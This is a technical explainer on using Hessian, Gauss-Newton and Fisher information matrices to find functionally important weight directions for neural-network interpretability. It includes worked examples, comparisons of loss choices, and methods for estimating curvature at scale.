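# Hessian and Fisher information methods for finding functionally important weight directions

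## What curvature says about a network's weights

Hessian and Fisher information methods measure how strongly different changes to a trained neural network's weights affect its behaviour. Large changes along some directions have almost no effect, while a small step along others immediately changes the outputs. The Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives that measures these differences in sensitivity. Fisher information is a closely related matrix from statistics that measures how fast a model's predicted distribution changes as its weights change.

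Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used second derivatives to decide which weights a network could do without, instead of the older rule that small weights matter least. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, pointed out that a network may need some of its small weights to keep its error low. Interpretability researchers have since used Hessians, the matrices of these second derivatives, to work out which parts of a network perform its computation.

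### Weights, loss and the quadratic approximation

The P weights of a network are the coordinates of a point in P-dimensional space. A weight direction is a unit vector in that space that specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others. It can change one weight alone or several together, for instance by raising one and lowering another by the same amount.

The loss L is a number that measures how badly the network does on some set of data. Its gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is a P-by-P table whose entry for weights i and j gives the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. For a small change δ to the weights, the loss changes by

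ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The term gᵀδ multiplies each weight's slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. The term δᵀHδ multiplies each entry of H by the changes in the corresponding pair of weights and adds up the results. This formula, called the quadratic approximation, leaves out third and higher derivatives, so it is reliable only for small enough steps.

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, which leaves only the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ. Real networks seldom stop exactly at a minimum of their training loss. To get around this, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of a modified network and those of the original on a chosen set of inputs. This loss is zero at the original weights and can never be negative,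 so those weights are a minimum wherever training stopped.

The curvature along a unit direction d is dᵀHd, and a step of length t along d from a minimum raises the loss by about ½t² times the curvature. The eigenvectors of H are the directions that H only rescales, and the scale factor, the eigenvalue λ, equals the curvature along the eigenvector. The Hessian always has P mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, so any change to the weights splits into components along them. If cᵢ is the size of the component along eigenvector i, the predicted increase in loss at a minimum is ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ². Eigenvectors are practical to work with because this sum has no cross terms, so each eigenvector's contribution can be computed separately and then added.

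### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, so that its output is uvx. Train it on one example, with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

L = ½(uv − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever uv = 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼), so its minima form a curve in the plane of u and v.

The slopes are (uv − 1)v for u and (uv − 1)u for v, and both vanish on the curve. Differentiating again gives v² for u twice, u² for v twice, and 2uv − 1 for the mixed derivative. At (1, 1) every entry equals one:

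| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 1 | 1 |
| **v** | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), so (1, 1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so (1, −1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. A step of 0.1 along the first eigenvector increases both weights and their product, which raises the loss by about 0.01. A step along the second increases one weight and decreases the other by the same amount, so their product stays at 1 to first order. This direction is tangent to the curve of minima at (1, 1).

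The zero eigenvalue means that the loss rises more slowly than the square of the step. The loss can still rise, and here it does. The curve of minima bends away from its tangent, so a straight step of length t ends at a loss of t⁴/8. The flat direction and the other eigenvalue also depend on where they are measured. At (2, ½), the flat direction is (4, −1)/√17 and the other eigenvalue is 4.25 instead of 2, although the network computes the same function.

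Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, give the general rule behind the example. If a continuous transformation of the weights leaves the loss unchanged, then wherever the gradient is zero, the transformation's initial direction is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. In the example, the transformation multiplies u and divides v by the same factor, so its initial direction from (1, 1) is (1, −1). In a two-layer linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, where C is no larger than N, the same reasoning gives N² zero eigenvalues and generally leaves NC nonzero ones. The two-weight network is the case N = C = 1, while a network with N = 20 and C = 3 has 400 flat directions and 60 curved ones.

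In practical networks, some weight changes also leave the output the same. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues note that the value and output weight matrices in a transformer's attention head affect the result only through their product, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

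### Why interpretability researchers want directions

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network has learned, which requires knowing the network's parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that neurons, attention heads and whole layers often fail to correspond to single computations, and that the weights form one long vector with no evident division into parts. When they decomposed a language model of 67 million parameters, the pieces they found in its attention layers typically spanned several heads. Single weights are even less suitable as parts. In the two-weight network, u can be 1 or 4 with no difference to the output, so its value alone explains very little.

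Curvature can rank directions by their effect on behaviour without assuming that neurons or individual weights are the units. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They trained small "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" with ten hidden neurons, kept only the part of each student's weights along the leading eigenvectors of the behavioural-loss Hessian, and counted how many eigenvectors the student needed to reach a given error. Up to the teacher's width, each neuron added to the student raised the count by 10.8. Beyond that width, each added neuron raised it by only 1.7, although every neuron brings 21 new parameters. Three pruning methods, which delete weights or neurons, kept retaining more parameters as the students widened, because the redundancy was spread over combinations of weights and could not be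 removed by deleting weights one at a time.

In networks that classify handwritten digits, Matveev and colleagues found that the count kept growing with width instead of leveling off. Each eigenvector also has one entry for every weight in the network, so it is hard to understand even once it has been found.

Other work gives some reason to expect that directions in weight space can be meaningful. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, used loss gradients to search for directions that act as small subnetworks. They almost perfectly recovered the subnetworks they had built into toy models. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, studied a matrix built from the same output derivatives as the behavioural-loss Hessian, but indexed by data points instead of weights. In networks trained on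 modular addition, where the learned algorithm is known, the matrix's top eigenvectors lined up with the sine and cosine features the algorithm uses. However, success on toy models does not always carry over. The local interaction basis, an earlier attempt by Apollo Research to use degeneracy for interpretability, worked on toy models but did not help on language models.

### Flat, degenerate and unused

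It is tempting to treat a direction of low curvature as spare capacity. That runs together three properties.

A direction is *flat* if the curvature along it is near zero at the trained weights. It is *degenerate* if the weights can move along it by a finite amount without changing the network's behaviour on the chosen data. It is *unused* if no mechanism in the network depends on the weights' component along it. "Mechanism" has no agreed definition, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues give a workable test for a given input. If a component of the weights is unused on that input, an experimenter can remove it, wholly or partly, without harming the output.

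All degenerate directions are flat, but not all flat directions are degenerate. In the two-weight network, the direction (1, −1)/√2 is flat but, strictly speaking, not degenerate, because a straight step along it raises the loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues describe other cases, including minima that form a cross. The example network has minima of this shape if its target is changed from 1 to 0. The loss becomes ½(uv)², its minima are the two axes, and every entry of the Hessian is zero at the origin. All directions there are flat, but the loss stays at zero only if one weight moves and the other does not.

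Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, move networks long distances through weight space by following flat directions. After each small step, they need a few steps of gradient descent to restore the original outputs, and they recompute the flat directions once the drift grows too large.

A direction can also be degenerate on the chosen data and still affect the network's output on other data. Suppose two inputs to a neuron are always equal on the chosen data. Raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount then has no effect, however large the change, unless the network is given data on which the two inputs differ. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, the method of *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), relies on this dependence on the data to look for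 components of the weights that can be removed on some of the network's inputs but are needed on others.

Testing weights one at a time can also miss the importance of redundant weights. Suppose a network's output is u + v, capped at 1, and both weights equal 1. Deleting either weight leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both reduces it to zero. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore require that unneeded components be removable in any combination, and they search for the combinations that do the most damage.

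Flat directions can be functionally important in real language models. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated curvature averaged over a large body of text and deleted low-curvature components from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Exact recitation of one set of memorised passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Arithmetic and recall of facts also suffered, while logical reasoning held up. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company that did the work, explains that a direction that matters a great deal to very few examples looks flat when curvature is averaged over many.

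Flat directions in weight space can matter for explaining how a network works, even though moving along them barely changes its outputs. Huang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to remember three binary values. The trained network stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points, internal states that stay constant while no input arrives. Moving the weights a long way along flat directions eliminated these fixed points. The internal state then drifted continuously within eight separate regions, but the network still answered correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

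Curvature measures how much the output would change if the weights moved, so a direction can have high curvature even if the network doesn't currently use it. For example, a weight that is currently zero contributes nothing but can still have high curvature. Matveev and colleagues found that their student networks needed roughly half as many eigenvectors when these were ranked by curvature times the square of the weights' component along each eigenvector, rather than by curvature alone.

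### From curvature to a claim about mechanisms

Anyone who reasons from curvature to mechanism makes several inferences in a row, and they follow roughly the order of the work.

1. *The loss and the data stand for the behaviour in question.* An investigator settles these first, together with the choice between the Hessian and its relatives. A direction that is flat on English prose may be steep on computer code.
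2. *The estimate is close to the true curvature.* For a network of 22 million weights the Hessian has nearly 500 trillion entries, so investigators compute products with it, or approximate it.
3. *Curvature at the trained weights predicts the effect of a change as large as a deletion.* Importance scores for weights and directions depend on this, as do edits that are supposed to stay within flat directions.
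4. *The size of the effect reflects use by a mechanism.* This is what allows someone to read meaning into a list of eigenvalues, or into the damage that follows when a layer loses its flat components.
5. *Directions with similar effects belong to the same mechanism.* Claims that two tasks share machinery often need this step, or something like it.

Ablation (removing a component and measuring what changes) can test the third inference directly. Testing the last two requires networks whose mechanisms are already known, and the early evidence on grouping is discouraging. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner grouped the weight components of 20 such toy networks by the similarity of their Fisher information. The groups scored −0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match to the known mechanisms. Grouping the components by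 whether the network depended on them for the same inputs scored 0.99.

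## Choosing the loss, the data and the matrix

Curvature depends on the choice of loss and inputs, so a weight direction with high curvature under one loss can be flat under another. The training loss is the obvious choice because it is already available, but its curvature depends on the network's mistakes as well as on what the network computes, and often on a weight penalty used in training. The first step in separating these contributions is to split the Hessian into two parts.

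### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual term

Let f(x) be the list of numbers that a network outputs for an input x. The weights affect the loss only through these outputs. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the slope with respect to each output times the slope of that output with respect to the weight, added up over the outputs. Differentiating this sum of products again gives

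H = G + R,

G = average of JᵀAJ,

R = average of Σₖ rₖ∇²fₖ.

The averages run over the examples in the dataset. J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, rₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k, and ∇²fₖ is the Hessian of that output. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and R is the residual term. For squared error and cross-entropy, A is never negative along any direction, so G isn't either. For squared error, rₖ is the output minus its target.

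In the two-weight network with output uv and target 1, J is (v, u). G has v² and u² on its diagonal and uv off the diagonal. R has zeros on its diagonal and uv − 1 off the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries of G and R add up to 2uv − 1, the mixed derivative found earlier.

At (2, 1) the network outputs 2, which is too high. A small step along (2, −1)/√5 leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the curvature of G in this direction is zero. The curvature of the Hessian is −0.8, because the step lowers the output slightly at second order and so reduces the loss. This negative curvature comes entirely from the network's error, so the Hessian's curvature in this direction would also be zero if the target were 2.

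R is zero if the network fits every example exactly. Otherwise its size depends on the errors and on how strongly the outputs curve as the weights change. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds R in terms of both. R can also be small because positive and negative residuals cancel over a large dataset, which happens when the labels are noisy but the network outputs the correct average label for each input. In language models, a small R depends on this cancellation, because the next word of ordinary text can't be predicted with certainty and the individual residuals stay large.

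Martens (2014) states in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix coincide for ReLU networks, because a ReLU has no curvature away from zero. This is true within a single layer's weights but not across layers. For example, the two-weight network has no nonlinearity, yet its R is nonzero wherever uv differs from 1. Martens gives a better reason to prefer G, though he labels it speculation. No example can contribute negative curvature to G, so examples cannot cancel each other, and a modest sample should give a more reliable estimate.

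### Fisher information and changes in predictions

A classifier or language model usually outputs one number, called a logit, for each class or word. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the label y.

The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − e, where p is the list of probabilities and e is a list with a one at the label and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives

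A = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The label has dropped out. The Gauss-Newton matrix for this loss therefore depends on the inputs and the model's predictions alone.

The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over inputs and labels, where each label y is drawn from the model's own predicted distribution p, and g is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the weights. This gradient is Jᵀ(e − p), where e is the one-hot vector for y, so each input contributes JᵀCJ, where C is the average of (e − p)(e − p)ᵀ over labels. C is the covariance matrix of e, which equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, so F = G.

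Martens shows that the equality holds for a wider family of losses, including squared error if the model's outputs are read as the means of normal distributions with fixed variance. With softmax, the equality also requires treating the logits as the network's outputs and softmax as part of the loss. Counting softmax as part of the network gives a different Gauss-Newton matrix.

Fisher information also measures how far predictions move. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old predictions to the new ones is the average, over labels drawn from the old predictions, of log p_old(y) − log p_new(y). It is zero when the weights have not moved. Its gradient there is also zero, because the probabilities always sum to one and their slopes therefore sum to zero. Its second derivative is the average of −∇²log p(y), and

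−∇²log p = ∇log p ∇log pᵀ − ∇²p / p.

Averaging the last term over labels multiplies it by p, which leaves the sum of ∇²p over all labels, and this is zero for the same reason as before. The remaining term, the average of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ, is F. A small weight change δ therefore shifts the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ. Computing this requires no correct answers, so unlabelled text is enough.

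### Using the dataset's labels instead

Many implementations use the dataset's labels instead of labels drawn from the model. This estimate, called the empirical Fisher, takes little compute but can differ greatly from the Fisher information.

Suppose a model with two classes gives probability 0.9 to class 1, and we want the curvature with respect to that class's logit. The squared gradient is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the label is class 1 and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is class 2. The Fisher information weights these values by the model's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.09. The empirical Fisher uses only the value for the label in the dataset, so a surprising or mislabelled example counts 81 times as much as an expected one. Over many similar examples, the two matrices agree if class 1 is the label 90% of the time. If it is the label only 70% of the time, the empirical Fisher averages 0.25,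 while the Fisher information is still 0.09.

Kunstner and colleagues gave a general argument against substituting the empirical Fisher for the Fisher information. The empirical Fisher uses the dataset's labels instead of labels drawn from the model's distribution, so it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher information. It approaches the Fisher information only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has seen enough data to find it. Good accuracy does not guarantee that these conditions hold. In their logistic regression examples, the models with wrong assumptions classified at least 85% of cases correctly, compared with 73% for the model with correct assumptions.

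The problem is worst for large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Their gradient on each example is close to zero, so the empirical Fisher is too, although the Hessian generally is not. In the two-weight network, the empirical Fisher is G times (uv − 1)². At (1, 1) it is zero in every direction, including the one in which the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 2. Someone relying on the empirical Fisher would conclude that neither weight mattered.

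The empirical Fisher measures the average squared size of the per-example gradients along each direction. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this explains its success in optimisers, which may benefit from smaller steps where gradients are noisy. They also found that terminology adds to the confusion, because statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix computed from sampled inputs and labels drawn from the model, which machine learning researchers just call the Fisher.

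The empirical Fisher is still commonly used in place of the Fisher. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) works mainly with the empirical version. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, describes it as popular for its computational advantages but warns that it differs from both the Fisher and the Gauss-Newton matrix. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a method for compressing language models, justifies using it by arguing that the correct label matters most for the loss. That is a reason to care about the correct label's gradient, but it does not make the square of that gradient a measure of curvature. Saving computation is also a weak justification, since Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per input from the model takes the same amount of computation and gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher.

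van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the options on a practical task. He trained image classifiers on five tasks in a row, using Fisher information to decide how firmly to hold each weight at its old value. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, averaged over 30 runs with the best penalty strength for each method.

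| How the Fisher was computed | Final accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, averaging over every class | 84.9% | 0.7 |
| Exactly, on 500 inputs | 84.6% | 0.7 |
| One label per input, drawn from the model | 83.8% | 0.7 |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.3% | 0.8 |
| Empirical Fisher, adding up the gradients of 128 examples before squaring | 83.4% | 0.7 |
| No protection of old weights | 69.5% | 1.3 |

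van de Ven recommends exact computation, on fewer inputs if necessary. The differences are modest: the gap between the exact and empirical versions is about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. On handwritten digits, an easier task, all five methods reached about 99%. The best penalty strength still varied enormously, with the batched version needing a value orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A rough Fisher can therefore be good enough to protect old skills once someone has tuned its overall scale. Interpreting individual eigenvalues is more demanding, because there is no final accuracy to tune against.

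### A loss for what the network does

The behavioural loss introduced earlier avoids the network's errors, because its targets are the network's own outputs. If w are the trained weights and δ is a change to them, it can be written as

B(δ) = average of ½‖f(x; w + δ) − f(x; w)‖².

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the behavioural loss for two reasons. It is guaranteed to have a minimum at the trained weights, and it can distinguish networks that behave differently but have the same average training loss. For example, a weight change might improve the answers on half the data and worsen them equally on the other half. This would raise the behavioural loss but leave the training loss unchanged.

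At the trained weights the gradient of B is exactly zero. The residual term vanishes too, because the difference between new and old outputs replaces rₖ and is zero on every input. Matveev and colleagues show that this leaves only the average of JᵀJ, which is the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error on the same inputs. It is also the Fisher information of a model that adds normally distributed noise of fixed variance to the outputs.

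Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that KL divergence may suit language models better than squared differences. As derived above, the Hessian of this behavioural loss is the language model's Fisher information, so computing the true Fisher already measures the loss's curvature.

The choice between squared differences in the logits and KL divergence still affects which directions look important. If a two-class model is 99% sure of its answer, KL divergence has a curvature of only 0.0099 with respect to the logit, because changing the logit barely moves the probabilities. With squared differences, the curvature is 1 however sure the model is. Squared differences also count a change that raises all logits equally, which has no effect on the probabilities. Matveev and colleagues used squared differences in the logits for their digit classifiers, so some of the directions they counted may hardly have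 affected the classifiers' predictions.

Under a behavioural loss, a network's mistakes also count as part of what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a transformer trained on modular addition that performs better when certain parts are removed. Removing them lowers the training loss but raises the behavioural loss. The behavioural loss is the right one for explaining the network as it is, but it will not separate a clean algorithm from the leftovers of unfinished training.

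### Which inputs, and how many

The number of inputs limits how many directions can have curvature. With n inputs and m outputs, J has nm rows, so the behavioural-loss Hessian has at most nm nonzero eigenvalues. Matveev and colleagues used 10,000 images and ten outputs, so at most 100,000 eigenvalues could be nonzero. Their largest digit classifier had 152,970 weights, so at least 52,970 directions had to be flat regardless of what the network had learned. A count of flat directions is therefore hard to interpret without the number of inputs.

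Neither the Fisher information nor the behavioural loss needs labels, so an investigator can use inputs from outside the training set. In *TPV*, Arpit (2026) tested whether the choice of inputs matters. He measured how much a network's outputs vary under small random changes to its weights, which to first order depends on the average of JᵀJ. Across 324 combinations of synthetic dataset, network and type of noise, the values on training and test inputs nearly matched, even for networks that generalised badly. They no longer matched when samples were few or the weight changes were large. Arpit also proved that the two values converge in very wide networks if the random changes are equally large in all directions.

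This match is reassuring about total curvature but is weaker evidence about individual directions, because two datasets can have the same sensitivity summed over all directions even if their steep directions differ. The training and test inputs also came from the same distribution, so the match may not hold for other kinds of input.

### Curvature that comes from weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty of ½β times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. For the two-weight network, the objective becomes

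½(uv − 1)² + ½β(u² + v²).

For β between 0 and 1, its minima are no longer a whole curve but two points, where u = v = ±√(1 − β). With β = 0.1, the network's output there is 0.9. The curvature at either point has three sources:

| Source of curvature | Along (1, 1)/√2 | Along (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix, equal to the Fisher information | 1.8 | 0 |
| Residual term | −0.1 | 0.1 |
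| Penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Hessian of the objective** | **1.8** | **0.2** |

The direction (1, −1)/√2 was flat without the penalty and now has curvature 2β, but its function has not changed. A small step along it still leaves the output the same to first order, and its Fisher information is still zero. Leaving the penalty out of the Hessian removes only half of this curvature. The other half comes from the residual term, because the penalty has pulled the output away from its target. The behavioural loss adds neither contribution, and its Hessian at the same weights has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.

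Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking*, work out this effect for linear networks of any width with one hidden layer, trained on squared error with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The linear network described earlier, with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, had 400 flat directions and 60 curved ones. By their formulas, once it has learned its whole task under mild weight decay, 57 of the 400 have curvature 2β, 289 have curvature β, and 54 are still flat. The Hessian of the training objective then has 406 nonzero eigenvalues instead of 60, although the Fisher information is zero along all 400 directions.

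The error itself is curved even along the 54 directions, which rotate the hidden units without changing the size of the weights or the network's output. Ersoy and colleagues show that the error's curvature along them is −β, which the penalty exactly cancels.

The penalty usually adds little curvature in any one direction, but the total can be large. In a network of a million weights, a β of 0.0005 adds 0.0005 to each of the Hessian's eigenvalues and 500 to their sum. This barely affects the largest eigenvalues, but it matters a lot when deciding which of the small ones are really zero. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, used Fisher information to estimate the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which requires the network to be well calibrated and at a local minimum. They trained their image classifiers with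 a β of 0.0005, and a minimum of the penalised objective is generally not a minimum of the data loss. Their main finding was that curvature rises along low-loss paths between trained networks, and both the Fisher estimates and the largest Hessian eigenvalue showed this. Near the ends of the paths, however, the Hessian eigenvalue dipped while the Fisher estimates did not. They attribute the dip to measuring the Hessian away from an exact minimum.

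Ersoy and colleagues also identify curvature that does carry information about the task. Their smallest example has four weights and computes a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. They call each product aᵢbᵢ a feature and give it a target value. If the loss constrains only a₁b₁, one direction is curved at an exact fit and three are flat. Constraining a₂b₂ as well makes one more direction curved, the one that changes a₂b₂. The other two directions, which trade off the weights within each product, stay flat.

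Constraining a new feature adds uuᵀ to the Hessian, where u is the gradient of that feature with respect to the weights. A previously flat direction d then has curvature (u·d)², which is nonzero only if moving along d changes the new feature to first order. At an exact fit with normally distributed noise, the Hessian is proportional to the Fisher information, so each independent constraint raises the rank of the Fisher information (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) by one.

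In a full network, a learned feature usually adds several constraints, so the Fisher rank is not a count of the features learned. In the linear network with 20 inputs and 3 outputs, learning the three features one after another raises the rank by 22, then 20, then 18. The one-for-one rule also requires an exact fit. Ersoy and colleagues have not yet tracked these spectra during the training of a nonlinear network.

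Fisher information describes the function that the network computes now, so it can also miss directions that matter for learning. Finding those directions requires the Hessian. If both weights of the two-weight network are zero, a small change to either one leaves the output at zero, so the Fisher information is zero in every direction. The Hessian of the penalised objective has eigenvalues β + 1 and β − 1 at this point. For β below 1, the second is negative, and training can lower the loss by moving along its eigenvector.

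### Matching the matrix to the question

| Question | Matrix | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How does the training objective curve at these weights? | Hessian of the objective, including any penalty | Mixes function, errors and weight decay |
| How will a weight change affect the error on labelled data? | Hessian of the data loss, together with its gradient | The gradient is rarely zero, and curvature can be negative |
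| How far will the predicted probabilities move? | Fisher information, equal to the Gauss-Newton matrix for softmax with cross-entropy | Small wherever the model is very confident |
| How far will the raw outputs move? | Hessian of the squared behavioural loss | Counts changes to logits that leave the probabilities alone |
| How large are the gradients of individual labelled examples? | Empirical Fisher | Goes to zero as the network fits its data |

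## Computing curvature without building the matrix

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied a language model with 168 million weights, which is small by current standards. Its Hessian has about 28 quadrillion entries and would fill more than 100 petabytes, while a vector with one entry per weight takes only 0.7 gigabytes. Practical methods therefore multiply the Hessian by a series of vectors, without ever storing the full matrix, and work out its properties from the results.

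### Hessian-vector products

Let d be a vector with one entry per weight, and g the gradient. Their product gᵀd is a single number, the slope of the loss along d. Differentiating it with respect to weight i, with d held fixed, gives the sum of Hᵢⱼdⱼ over all j, which is entry i of Hd. So

Hd = ∇(gᵀd).

A forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass computes g. A second backward pass, through the whole calculation of gᵀd, then gives Hd. In the two-weight network, with d = (1, 0), gᵀd is (uv − 1)v. Its derivatives with respect to u and v are v² and 2uv − 1. Both equal 1 at u = v = 1, so Hd = (1, 1), which is the first column of the Hessian found earlier.

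Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that a Hessian-vector product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and uses two to three times as much memory. A product with the Gauss-Newton matrix uses about half the memory and takes nearly half the time of a Hessian product. It multiplies d by J, then by A, then by Jᵀ. They also warn that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, changes the matrix from one product to the next, so dropout has to be off.

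Software that spreads a large model over many processors often discards the records that a second backward pass needs. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid the problem by computing two ordinary gradients at slightly different weights:

Hd ≈ [g(w + εd) − g(w − εd)] / 2ε.

If ε is too large, higher derivatives distort the answer. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. On a model of 160 million weights, Granziol and Juarev found clear outlying eigenvalues for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the outliers vanished and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix, so someone who tried only one of those two values might have concluded that the model had no especially steep directions.

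### Finding the steepest directions

Power iteration starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the vector gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. For a Hessian, this may be a direction of negative curvature. If the second-largest eigenvalue is 90% of the largest in absolute value and the two components start out equal, the second component is 12% as large as the first after 20 steps and 0.5% as large after 50. To find the next eigenvector, one repeats the process while removing any component along the first.

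Lanczos iteration needs far fewer products with H than power iteration because it uses all the vectors it computes, not just the last. Each step multiplies the newest vector by H, subtracts the result's components along all earlier vectors, and rescales what is left to length one. After m steps, this gives m perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, qₘ. The numbers qᵢᵀHqⱼ form a small m-by-m matrix T, whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. These eigenvalues, known as Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H, and those at the two ends of the spectrum converge first. Adding up the vectors qᵢ, weighted by the entries of an eigenvector of T, gives an approximate eigenvector of H.

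In exact arithmetic, each product overlaps only with the two most recent vectors, so a program could subtract those two components and discard the older vectors. In practice, rounding errors cause the iteration to find the same eigenvectors again and list their eigenvalues several times. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several of these "ghost" eigenvalues within 25 steps on a model of 1.5 billion weights. A count of steep directions would then include the same direction more than once. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy after about 100 steps, whatever the numerical precision, so they kept every vector. For 1,200 steps, this took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 processors.

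### Estimating the whole spectrum

Lanczos iteration can also estimate how all P eigenvalues are distributed, a method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. It starts from a random unit vector, whose squared component along each eigenvector is 1/P on average. A group of 1,000 eigenvalues should therefore account for about 1,000/P of the vector's squared length. The squared first entry of each eigenvector of T estimates this share for the eigenvalues near the corresponding Ritz value. Multiplying the share by P gives the approximate number of eigenvalues near that Ritz value.

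These shares also help identify ghosts, because a single real eigenvalue should have a share of roughly 1/P. In one of Granziol's runs on the 1.5-billion-weight model, a stray outlier had a share of about 10⁻²⁷, whereas 1/P was about 10⁻⁹.

Averaging over several random starts reduces the noise, but Meterez and colleagues found one start sufficient and used their compute for more steps instead. Each product used 10 million tokens, so a run of 1,200 steps processed 12 billion, four times as many as the model was trained on.

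### Estimating the trace and the diagonal

The trace of H is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Hutchinson's estimator approximates it by drawing a vector d whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computing dᵀHd, and averaging over many draws. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), the vector (1, 1) gives 4 and (1, −1) gives 0. Their average is 2, the correct trace.

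Multiplying each entry of d by the same entry of Hd, instead of adding up the products, estimates the diagonal. For weight i the result is

Hᵢᵢ + sum over j ≠ i of Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ.

The second term averages to zero over many draws, but in a single draw it can be much larger than a small diagonal entry, because it sums one term for every other weight in the network. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so estimating individual diagonal entries takes many more draws than estimating the trace.

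A Hessian's trace is also easy to misread because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. *Can Hessian-Based Insights Support Fault Diagnosis in Attention-based Models?* (Jahan and Rahman, 2025) describes layers with a negative trace as concave. One of these layers had a trace of −5.72, but its listed eigenvalues included both 0.45 and −0.42, so the loss curves upward in at least one direction. The Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher information have no negative eigenvalues, so this cancellation can't occur in their traces.

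The table shows how much computation each method needs if every product uses two ordinary gradients. A pass means going through all the chosen data once.

| Quantity | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| One Hessian-vector product | 2 | 2 |
| Top eigenvector, t power-iteration steps | 2t | 2t |
| Top eigenvectors, m Lanczos steps | 2m | 2m |
| Whole spectrum, s random starts of m steps | 2sm | 2sm |
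| Trace or diagonal, s random vectors | 2s | 2s |

### Working on one layer at a time

Setting d to zero outside one layer and keeping only that layer's entries of Hd gives exact products with the layer's own block of the Hessian. For small layers, the block itself can be built. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, computed the exact Fisher information of every layer in a 20-layer image classifier. For larger layers, K-FAC approximates the block in a form whose eigenvectors can all be computed at once.

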